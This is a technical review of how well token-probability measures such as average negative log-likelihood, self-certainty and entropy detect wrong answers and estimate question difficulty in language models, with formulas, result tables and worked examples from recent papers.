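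For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than correct responses to a single question. The top token's log-probability had a within-question AUROC near or below 0.5 for both Qwen3 models and Gemma 4-26B. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC was near 0.5 on all four measures. Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well, so within-question performance depends on the model.

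*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found similar results with other confidence scores. The within-question AUROC of these scores was often close to 0.5 on harder combinations of model and benchmark, and reached about 0.7 only on some easier ones. It therefore matters whether a published AUROC for reasoning compares responses to the same question or pools responses across questions, because a pooled AUROC of 0.75 could come entirely from differences between questions.

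One problem is that the average depends on the kind of text a response contains. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting all had higher certainty than ordinary words, in every model and on every measure. When the tokeniser split a word into pieces, the later pieces had higher certainty than the first. So a solution written mostly in equations can have a lower average NLL than one that explains the same steps in prose. Dropping the later pieces of words and numbers from the average did not consistently improve the ranking.

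### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, replaced the probability of the chosen token with a measure of the model's whole distribution. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_i(j)\big),$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. At each position, the inner sum divided by $V$, with its sign reversed, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Self-certainty is zero if every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more peaked. A high value therefore means high certainty, the reverse of average NLL.

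Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the self-certainty is 0.43. If they are 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.32. The top token's NLL is 0.36 in both cases. Self-certainty rises because two of the alternatives are now very improbable, even though the second most likely token has risen from 0.1 to 0.28. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chosen token supplies only one of 100,000 terms, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the other probabilities are.

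Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the one with the highest score. On the LiveBench-Math benchmark, accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses when the score was self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 when it was perplexity or one of the other measures.

Length is one likely reason, since perplexity favoured longer responses and self-certainty did not. On another set of problems, perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself. Unanswered responses can't explain the LiveBench-Math result, because the researchers had removed them before selecting.

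The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four ways of choosing an answer, with 32 samples per question for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other benchmarks. The task in CRUXEval is to give the output of short Python programs.

| Benchmark | First usable answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Vote weighted by self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
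| GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Choosing answers by self-certainty alone was 3 to 8 percentage points better than taking the first usable answer, but 2 to 7 points worse than a majority vote. Where answers could be compared, agreement between samples was a more useful signal than self-certainty.

The last column combines the two. It ranks the $N$ responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$, with $p = 1.2$. Setting $p$ to zero gives a majority vote, and a very large $p$ gives the most certain response all the influence. The weighted vote beat the majority vote by at most 0.7 points, and the best $p$ changed with the number of samples. A single run on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had a similar result on MATH problems of medium difficulty. Self-certainty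 alone reached 84.1%, the majority vote 87.6% and the weighted vote 88.1%.

Computing self-certainty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services don't return. Later papers approximate it from the 20 most probable tokens.

### The whole trace, its weakest stretch or its end

An average over the whole trace can hide a breakdown in the middle. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score parts of a trace. They start from a confidence value for each token position,

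$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)},$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ to $p_t^{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest probabilities at that position. Despite the minus sign, a high value means high confidence. When the top token takes nearly all the probability, the other $k-1$ tokens have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms. The formula is easy to mistake for average NLL, which runs in the opposite direction and uses only the chosen token.

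They turned these values into a score for the trace in several ways:

- **Whole trace:** the mean over all tokens.
- **Weakest stretches:** the mean confidence in each overlapping window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, averaged over the lowest tenth of the windows. A stricter version uses only the lowest window.
- **Tail:** the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.

Fu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem and took a vote weighted by each score. For the partial scores, they also discarded the least confident traces before voting, keeping either 90% or 10%. The table summarises their results for three models on four mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, 14 combinations in all, as the change in accuracy compared with an unweighted majority vote:

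| Score | Traces kept | Mean change (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | All | +0.1 | −0.1 to +0.4 |
| Weakest tenth | 90% | −0.4 | −2.2 to +0.7 |
| Weakest tenth | 10% | +1.3 | −3.8 to +9.9 |
| Tail | 90% | +0.4 | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Tail | 10% | +2.3 | −4.0 to +14.3 |

The tail did better than the weakest tenth on average. But the comparison with the whole trace is unfair, because only the partial scores were used to discard 90% of the traces. With mild filtering, all three performed about as well as the plain vote, so the severe filtering may account for much of the gain.

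The competitions are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so the largest gain, from 69.6% to 83.9%, amounts to about four problems. On the same competition, severe filtering by tail confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong traces.

Voting accuracy tests a score only indirectly, because the vote can fail even when the score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with four responses that share the same wrong answer and a fifth that is right. If the right response has a weight of 2 and each wrong one a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

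Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured the ranking directly and found a simpler explanation for the lowest-window score. The experiment used 16 traces for each of 500 problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The within-question AUROCs, for detecting right answers, were:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trace is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
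| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the traces from shortest to longest worked better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about equally well on GSM8K. Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than guessing. Mean confidence over the whole trace behaved the same way.

The lowest window average depends on trace length because a longer trace has more places where confidence can dip. In practice confidence drifts slowly, so whole windows can be low. If it varied independently from token to token, averaging over 2,048 tokens would shrink its standard deviation by a factor of about 45, and the lowest window average would barely change as the trace grew.

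Mallappa checked this within single traces. As the scored part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems in this experiment had both right and wrong answers, so the margins of error are wide (0.37 to 0.61 for the corrected MATH500 figure). Many traces were also shorter than one window, so their lowest window was the whole trace. The model is much smaller than those Fu and colleagues tested, and the problems are easier. Even with these limits, the result makes trace length a necessary baseline for any confidence score on reasoning, as it was for the total NLL of mathematical solutions.

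A window of low confidence can also reflect ordinary hesitation. In Mallappa's data, confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in right and wrong traces. On MATH500, wrong traces contained somewhat more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right traces.

Fu and colleagues also used the lowest window to stop weak traces early. Their more aggressive setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than voting over 512 full traces, though part of that saving came from ending sampling once the answers agreed. In Mallappa's simulations, stopping traces by confidence did no better than sampling fewer traces with the same amount of compute.

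Other evidence favours the end of a trace over its middle. Zhou and colleagues divided each response into the reasoning, the text after it and the final answer. They scored each part by the gap between the log-probabilities of the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens. The final answer gave the highest within-question AUROC for four of the five models. For the fifth, Gemma 4-E4B, the text after the reasoning gave the highest.

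The beginning of the trace was more informative about whether the model would get a question right in general. Zhou and colleagues used both findings in a voting system that uses certainty near the start to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. The system reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a 256-response majority vote, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The token savings came from the early scores, while the benefit of weighting the votes varied by model.

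The choice of region can hardly matter when the goal is to rank models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) selects each model's most confident traces, evaluates the quality of their reasoning and ranks the models by the result. Selecting traces by their least likely 10% of tokens gave almost the same ranking as selecting them by the mean log-probability of the full trace (correlation 0.983). This result compares models, so it doesn't show that the two scores rank individual traces similarly.

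### How uncertainty changes along the trace

An average is the same whether uncertainty falls steadily or rises towards the end. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, keep some of that information in what they call a trace profile. At every token position, they compute three measures:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- the product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token
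- the sensitivity of $p$ to small changes in the model's parameters, which they use to estimate how well the training data supports the prediction.

They repeat all three for the final answer, measuring at each point in the trace how uncertain the model is about its eventual answer. They reduce each of the six resulting series to five numbers: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. A logistic regression trained on labelled traces then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

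The table gives AUROCs for the full profile and for self-certainty averaged over the trace. It also includes a reduced profile based only on $p(1-p)$ for the tokens of the trace, which a developer can compute from ordinary log-probabilities. ProntoQA is a set of small logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, full profile | GSM8K, $p(1-p)$ only | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, full profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
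|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.679 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the profile reached 0.783, while the plain average of self-certainty was no better than guessing. This advantage disappeared for Qwen-3 on the same problems. On ProntoQA, the profile was clearly useful only for some models.

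These figures overstate what the shape of the trace adds. The classifier that used the profile was trained on labelled examples, while self-certainty used none. The profile also includes average levels of uncertainty, not just their change over time. Grünefeld and colleagues did not compare it with average NLL or with trace length. A fairer test would train the same classifier on those two numbers alone, then measure how much adding the remaining features improves it.

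The most consistent pattern was in the slope, with uncertainty usually falling less over the course of wrong traces than right ones. The paper's abstract and detailed results agree on this, but its discussion states the reverse. How closely uncertainty followed a straight line was less dependable. Right traces were more linear in Llama-3.1, while wrong traces were more linear in the models trained specifically for reasoning.

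Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens of GSM8K traces. A system could use this to abandon a bad trace early, but many solutions to these school problems are only a few hundred tokens long, so 300 tokens may cover most of the trace.

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network to learn the useful patterns. The network receives only the sequence of top-20 confidence values, without the question or the text. They used 1,200 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with 128 traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and trained and tested the network on separate questions.

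The network ranked traces better than the tail's average confidence did at every tail length tested, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048. A 64-token window was generally more informative the nearer it was to the end of the trace, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results on final answers. But Mallappa found that length alone predicted correctness well for the same model, and a network given the whole of a short trace may be able to detect its length.

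### Code and agents

Programs have no single short answer to vote on, so a score for each sample is more useful for code than for mathematics. Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models, and the advantage grew with the number of samples. For the Qwen model, it also beat asking the model to pick the most consistent of its own programs.

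These results show that self-certainty can improve the choice between programs, but they don't show how often the chosen program is wrong. The evidence from Bouchard and colleagues favours the least likely token or the highest token entropy over the average for detecting wrong programs.

For agents, the available evidence compares types of task rather than individual runs. Ríos-García and colleagues pooled the tokens GPT-OSS-120B wrote across all runs in each task environment, excluding control tokens. Average NLL was at most 0.22 in the three environments with well-defined procedures: training a model to predict material properties, building surfaces for catalysis studies and running molecular simulations. It was 0.27 in the three that involved identifying ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from spectra and planning a chemical synthesis.

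The environments with higher average NLL also required more help before the agent improved. In one experiment, the researchers started an agent partway through an earlier successful run. When the task was to predict material properties, the first one or two steps of that run raised the success rate above its usual level. In the three environments with an average NLL of 0.27, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole run.

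The difference of 0.05 may partly reflect the kind of text each task requires. Chemical structures and reports on spectra could be less predictable than routine code and file names, even when the agent is right. Pooling the tokens also gives long runs more weight than short ones. Most importantly, the analysis did not test whether failed runs had a higher average NLL than successful runs in the same environment. A developer would need to know this to use the score as a warning.

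Averaging over a whole agent run dilutes the signal from a single uncertain token the most. In a run of 20,000 tokens with an average NLL of 0.20, a wrong file name written as one token with probability 0.3 raises the average by only 0.00005. Scoring each tool call separately would make such a token much easier to detect.

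## Whether the score measures how hard a question is

Developers also use average NLL to estimate how hard a question is, for example to decide how much computation to use on it. This requires a stronger assumption than error detection, because a model's answer to an easy question can have a high average NLL, and its wrong answer to a hard question can have a low one.

### Three kinds of difficulty

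A question can be difficult because people often get it wrong, because the model often gets it wrong, or because a solution takes a lot of work. Many people can't name the capital of Burkina Faso, but a large language model very likely can, and the answer is one word. Adding forty three-digit numbers takes a lot of work, but a careful person usually succeeds.

Research on exams mostly measures a question's difficulty by how often people get it wrong. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2025), in *Are You Doubtful?*, used the share of students who answered correctly. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, used experts' ratings of competition problems as a substitute and compared some of the ratings with contestants' scores.

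Researchers measure how often a model fails by giving it the same question several times. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels a question easy if the model gets it right three times out of three, and hard otherwise. This rule is noisy, because a question that the model gets right 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of being labeled easy. *LPDS* instead gives the model a thousand variants of one problem, with different names and numbers, and records which ones it gets wrong.

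Work is the hardest of the three to measure. Solution length is a rough guide, but it also depends on how wordy the solver is. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o's ratings of the problems' mathematical complexity. These ratings come closest to measuring work, but they are one model's judgement.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

Average NLL can rate an easy question as harder than one the model gets wrong. Suppose a user asks a model to name a city, and the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to each of fifty one-token answers. All fifty answers are correct, but each has a very high NLL of 3.91. The user then asks for 4,827 × 6,394. The model answers 30,864,838 and assigns every token a probability of 0.98, so the average NLL is only 0.02, even though the correct product is 30,863,838.

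A short calculation shows what the score mixes together. Let $q$ be the total probability that the model gives to acceptable answers, and suppose it divides $q$ equally among $m$ of them, each one token long. The NLL of an acceptable answer is then

$$-\ln\frac{q}{m} = -\ln q + \ln m .$$

The first term reflects how hard the question is for this model, since $1-q$ is how often the model would fail if it sampled many answers at temperature 1. The second term depends only on how many acceptable answers there are. For the city question, the terms are 0 and 3.91. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the terms are 0.69 and 0. A question with one right answer would have an NLL of 3.91 only if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.02.

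The formula applies only to acceptable answers. When the model writes a wrong answer, the NLL depends on the probability of that wrong answer, which is why the multiplication question gets such a low score.

If every question has the same number $m$ of acceptable answers, $\ln m$ is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. This is nearly true of arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions. In a mixed workload, requests for a name, a slogan or a gift idea can outrank hard calculations. The effect is strongest for short answers.

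Fixing the answer format and using semantic entropy, two remedies for uncertain wording, don't help when a question has many acceptable answers. A fixed format still allows any city, and semantic entropy is also 3.91 because each of the fifty cities counts as a different meaning. The safest approach is to compare scores only between questions of the same type.

### Exam questions and students

Zotos and colleagues tested whether questions that are hard for students also make models uncertain. They used 819 questions from a first-year biopsychology course, 667 from the United States medical licensing exam and 793 from Cambridge reading tests. Nine open-weight models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters answered each question by giving the letter of an option. Because the order of the options can affect the choice, the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over up to ten different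 orders.

The score was the probability of the correct option, so computing it requires the answer key. Because it is based on the reference answer rather than the model's own output, a confident mistake makes a question look hard by this score but easy by average NLL.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the share of students who answered correctly. Zotos and colleagues report its typical error, not correlations. Comparing that error with the error from always guessing the mean gives the approximate share of the variation between questions that each set of inputs explains:

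| Input to the prediction | Biopsychology | Medical licensing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | 21% | 3% | None |
| Option probabilities from nine models | 22% | 4% | 7% |
| Both | 33% | 15% | 17% |

The probabilities add information beyond the text, but the text and probabilities together still leave most of the variation unexplained. The result also depends on nine models and on training with student data, so a single model's score would probably do worse.

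A very capable model's scores can be a poor predictor of which questions students find hard. Qwen2.5-72B answered 94% of the biopsychology questions correctly and assigned an average probability of 0.97 to the options it got right. Its scores therefore have little room to vary between questions that half the students miss and questions that almost nobody misses. For this reason, Zotos and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on primary-school exams.

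### Competition mathematics

Helzerman and colleagues tested average log-probability directly. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, solved 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and Omni-MATH, at temperature zero. The researchers then fitted straight-line models that predicted the experts' difficulty ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each one explained, adjusted for the number of inputs:

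| Input to the prediction | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Whether the solution was right | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Number of tokens in the solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Solution length and lowest log-probability | 19.7% | 10.3% |
| All measures except the average | 30.2% | 18.4% |
| All measures | 30.2% | 18.4% |

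The average negative log-likelihood explained almost none of the variation in the ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.1, and adding it to the other measures made no difference. The paper's abstract mentions moderate correlations for log-probabilities, but these come from the least likely token.

The result for the least likely token is partly an effect of length, but using it alongside length still explained 2 to 4 percentage points more than length alone. Restricting the search to the final answer didn't help, because the lowest log-probability there correlated only weakly with difficulty and with correctness.

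Even the better measures failed on the hardest problems. On 360 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, solution length and lowest log-probability both had correlations below 0.10 with the difficulty ratings. These problems cover only three levels, which would weaken any correlation, but contestants' scores still had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. The models' accuracy stayed about the same across the three levels while human accuracy fell, so a score based on a model's behaviour had little chance of matching the ratings.

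For the six models tested, Helzerman and colleagues' results give developers no reason to use average NLL to sort mathematics problems by human difficulty. Counting tokens is simpler and worked much better. None of the six was a reasoning model, and stronger models might behave differently.

### Variants of the same problem

*LPDS* concerns difficulty for the model itself. The experiments use templates for school mathematics, finance and engineering problems, in which names and numbers can change while the solution method stays the same. Each subject had 100 templates, and a model answered 1,000 variants of each template with greedy decoding. Every variant asked for one number, so differences in the number of acceptable answers can't explain the results.

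The AUROC compares right and wrong responses within each template, then averages over the templates, giving more weight to those with more pairs to compare. It therefore measures whether a score can identify the harder variants of one problem, not whether it can tell hard problems from easy ones. On the school mathematics templates, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-certainty | Distance from correct responses |
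|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The AUROC for perplexity was below 0.5 for every model, so wrong responses tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. Across all three subjects, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 17 of 19 model-subject combinations, though many were close to 0.5. The perplexity of the question's own text was no better, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54.

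One possible cause is that a model reproduces the solution to a familiar problem with high probability, even though the changed numbers require a different solution. The school mathematics templates come from GSM8K, whose problems may be in the models' training data. *LPDS* doesn't test this explanation, which wouldn't account for every result in the table. For Llama-3.1-70B, perplexity ranked responses the wrong way while entropy ranked them the right way. This is odd because under greedy decoding both normally rise when the most probable token loses probability.

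An AUROC of 0.28 would be as useful as 0.72 if a developer knew in advance to reverse the score. But perplexity ranks answers in the usual direction on trivia questions, so the developer would need labelled examples of each task to find out whether to reverse the score.

The last column of the table shows that the responses did contain information about failure. The method in that column averages the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token, over the response. It then measures how far that average is from the averages for up to 200 correct responses to other variants of the template. Counting the edits needed to turn a response into the nearest correct one also worked, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.84 across models and subjects. Both methods require correct solutions to nearly identical problems, which few developers have outside a benchmark.

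### High entropy on easy problems

Average NLL could still sort problems by difficulty if it rose steadily from easy to hard, but *DiffAdapt* reports a different pattern for reasoning models. Liu, Hu and their co-authors took 300 mathematics problems at each of GPT-4o's difficulty levels, sampled ten solutions to each problem at temperature 0.6, and averaged the entropy over all tokens.

Entropy followed a U-shaped curve as difficulty increased for all three models tested. It was high on the easiest problems, although the models usually solved them. It was 21% to 25% lower on problems of medium difficulty, then rose again on hard problems, where accuracy fell. For one of the smaller models, entropy stayed low from level 3 to level 6. Average NLL would probably follow a similar curve, since it is closely related to entropy when a model samples its answers, but the experiment didn't measure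 it.

An invented example shows what a single threshold does with such a curve. Each group has 100 questions, and for simplicity every question in a group has the same score:

| Group | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 15 | 0.31 |
| Hard | 60 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.35 sends the easy and hard groups to a larger model but not the medium group. This catches 65 of the 80 errors, but 135 of the 200 questions sent already had right answers. Sending only the hard group would catch 60 errors with half as many questions, but no threshold can do that because the easy and hard groups have the same score.

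A small change in the hard group's score can change which group a threshold escalates. If the hard group scored 0.44, a threshold of 0.42 would escalate only that group. If it scored 0.37, a threshold of 0.38 would escalate only the easy group and catch 5 errors, compared with about 27 from escalating 100 questions at random. In one of the three models, a Nemotron model with 1.5 billion parameters, hard problems had the highest entropy, so a high threshold would work better for that model.

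A correlation coefficient can also miss a U-shaped relationship. In the invented example, the correlation between difficulty level and score is exactly zero, although the score depends on the level. Plotting the average score at each level would show the pattern. A U-shape probably doesn't explain the weak result for average log-probability in competition mathematics, since average log-probability fell slightly on HARP as problems got harder.

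Liu and colleagues attribute the high entropy on easy problems to overthinking, in which a model keeps exploring after it could have answered. Zhou and colleagues found that models are less certain about ordinary words than about digits and symbols, so easy problems could also have higher entropy if their solutions contain more prose. Short solutions could have higher average entropy because the opening, where many phrasings are possible, makes up a larger share of the text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

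Among hard problems, the relation between uncertainty and wrong answers can reverse. *ARES* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images and text, counted the high-entropy tokens in each response. Correct responses had fewer of them than wrong responses on easy problems but more on hard problems, where correct responses were also usually longer. Unlike an average, a count rises with response length, so this result may not hold for average NLL. But it suggests that uncertainty in a long solution can be a sign of useful exploration.

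*DiffAdapt* sorts problems by accuracy as well as entropy. For two of its models, it labels a problem "normal" if at least 85% of the sampled solutions are right and the entropy is at most 0.35, and "hard" if fewer than 60% are right. It labels every other problem "easy", including any that the model solves 70% of the time. Separating the two high-entropy ends of the curve therefore requires knowing the correct answers.

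A small classifier then learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden state after it has processed the question, and the predicted label determines the prompt, temperature and token limit. Hard problems get half the usual token limit, because the model will probably fail anyway. This used 22% fewer tokens than treating every problem as normal for Qwen3-4B, and about 10% fewer for two other models. The paper varies the thresholds, the classifier and the amount of training data, but doesn't test labels based on accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much the entropy contributes.

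### Estimates made before the model answers

Zhu and colleagues also estimate difficulty from the hidden state at the end of the question, and they train directly on whether the answers are right. A small network predicts how good a sample answer will be from the hidden state at each of its tokens. The training target at the last token is the answer's actual grade, and the target at each earlier token is the network's own prediction one token later. Information about the grade gradually spreads back to the start, until the network can predict the answer's quality from the question alone.

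For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, the AUROCs for telling easy questions from hard ones were:

| Question set | Hidden state | Agreement between sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions about images) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ScienceQA | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
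| GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The hidden state did best on every set, and using it did not require the model to write any tokens. Its lead was almost zero on GSM8K, perhaps because many errors in multi-step arithmetic happen during the working and are hard to predict from the question.

The main drawback is the need for training. A network trained on ScienceQA reached 0.89 on MMBench, but one trained on StrategyQA reached only 0.66 on CommonsenseQA. A network trained on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states did no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B's, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.50. Each model therefore needs its own network and its own graded answers, and the developer needs access to the hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide.

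Zhu and colleagues did not compare the hidden state with average NLL, so their results don't show how much better the hidden state is. In principle, its advantage is clearer on open-ended questions, because a network trained on grades can learn that requests to name a city never go wrong and that long multiplications often do, however the model spreads its probability. On two sets of open-ended questions about images, where another model graded the answers, the method reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.92 across two models. But it gives every answer to a question the same value, so it can't help choose between them.

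## Comparing scores between models of different size and training

Switching to another model can change how well average NLL ranks answers by their risk of error, and it can change the risk that a given value indicates. Suppose two models get the same questions right, and model B's average NLL is half of model A's on every answer. Their AUROCs are identical, but a threshold of 0.30 for model A corresponds to 0.15 for model B. A developer who kept the threshold at 0.30 would flag fewer of B's answers.

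### Model size and ranking

Four of the six models that Aichberger and colleagues tested belong to one family, Llama-3.1. They have 8 or 70 billion parameters, and each size comes as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned one. With a model as judge, the mean AUROCs of total and average NLL over the three question sets were:

| Model | Short phrases, total | Short phrases, average | Full sentences, total | Full sentences, average |
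|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.532 |
| 8B tuned | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.615 | 0.542 |
| 70B base | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.649 | 0.529 |
| 70B tuned | 0.699 | 0.695 | 0.562 | 0.539 |

Among the base models, size made almost no difference to AUROC. On short phrases, AUROC was slightly lower for the tuned 70B model than for the others, but the gap is within the margin of error. On full sentences, tuning lowered the AUROC of total negative log-likelihood by 0.034 for the small model and 0.087 for the large one. The large model's drop is far too big to be noise, and most of it came from TriviaQA, where AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.543. Average negative log-likelihood had no such drop, but its AUROC was already close to chance. Tuning may have changed how sentence length relates to errors, which would affect the total more than the average.

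Tuning also changed which method worked best. Total NLL scored higher than discrete semantic entropy on the 70B base model's sentences (0.649 vs. 0.571) but lower on the tuned model's sentences (0.562 vs. 0.600).

The widest test of average NLL across sizes comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, who ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro. Their token-based score is one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks answers exactly as average NLL does. It covers the whole reply, including a short explanation and a confidence figure that the prompt asked for. The AUROCs for the Qwen3 family were:

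| Parameters | Base | Tuned | Tuned, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.713 |
| 1.7B | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.786 |
| 4B | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| 8B | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.785 |
| 14B | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.809 |
| 32B | – | 0.688 | 0.791 |
| 235B | – | 0.704 | 0.761 |

The base models' AUROC barely changed between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, although their accuracy rose from 27.5% to 59.3%. The tuned models' AUROC rose with size, apart from a sharp dip at 8 billion parameters. In reasoning mode, AUROC stopped improving at about 4 billion.

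Results for other families are just as mixed. The AUROC for tuned Llama-3.1 models rose from 0.539 at 8 billion parameters to 0.615 at 405 billion. But it was lower for GPT-4.1 (0.684) than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (0.727), and lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.661) than for the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.683). Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models generally give more reliable estimates, which is too strong a claim for average negative log-likelihood.

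Their comparison is also weakened by using different sets of questions for different models. They discarded replies that did not follow the required format, on average 17% of them and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3-0.6B. Reasoning models also lost replies that ran out of tokens, which probably happened more often on hard questions.

A more accurate model makes different errors, even on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates worked better for Gemma-2B than for the larger Gemma-7B, and suggest that stronger models make fewer but subtler mistakes. Such a shift can lower the AUROC. Suppose a small model makes 60 obvious errors, each with a higher NLL than 90% of its right answers, and 40 subtle ones, each with a higher NLL than 50% of them. The AUROC is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. If a larger model makes 10 obvious and 30 subtle errors, and those percentages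 stay the same, the AUROC falls to 0.60 even though the model makes 60 fewer errors.

Studies of other uncertainty scores also find no consistent benefit from model size. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) reports no steady trend with size across Gemma 3 models on TriviaQA. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), AUROC varied less across twelve models that accept images and text (0.67 to 0.75) than across scoring methods (0.59 to 0.74).

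### The same value in a small and a large model

Calibration does improve with size, but mostly because accuracy does. If a model is overconfident at every level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Applying this to the Qwen3 base models that Tao and colleagues tested gives:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.275 | 0.546 | 0.82 |
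| 1.7B | 0.374 | 0.435 | 0.81 |
| 4B | 0.526 | 0.324 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.556 | 0.310 | 0.87 |
| 14B | 0.593 | 0.270 | 0.86 |

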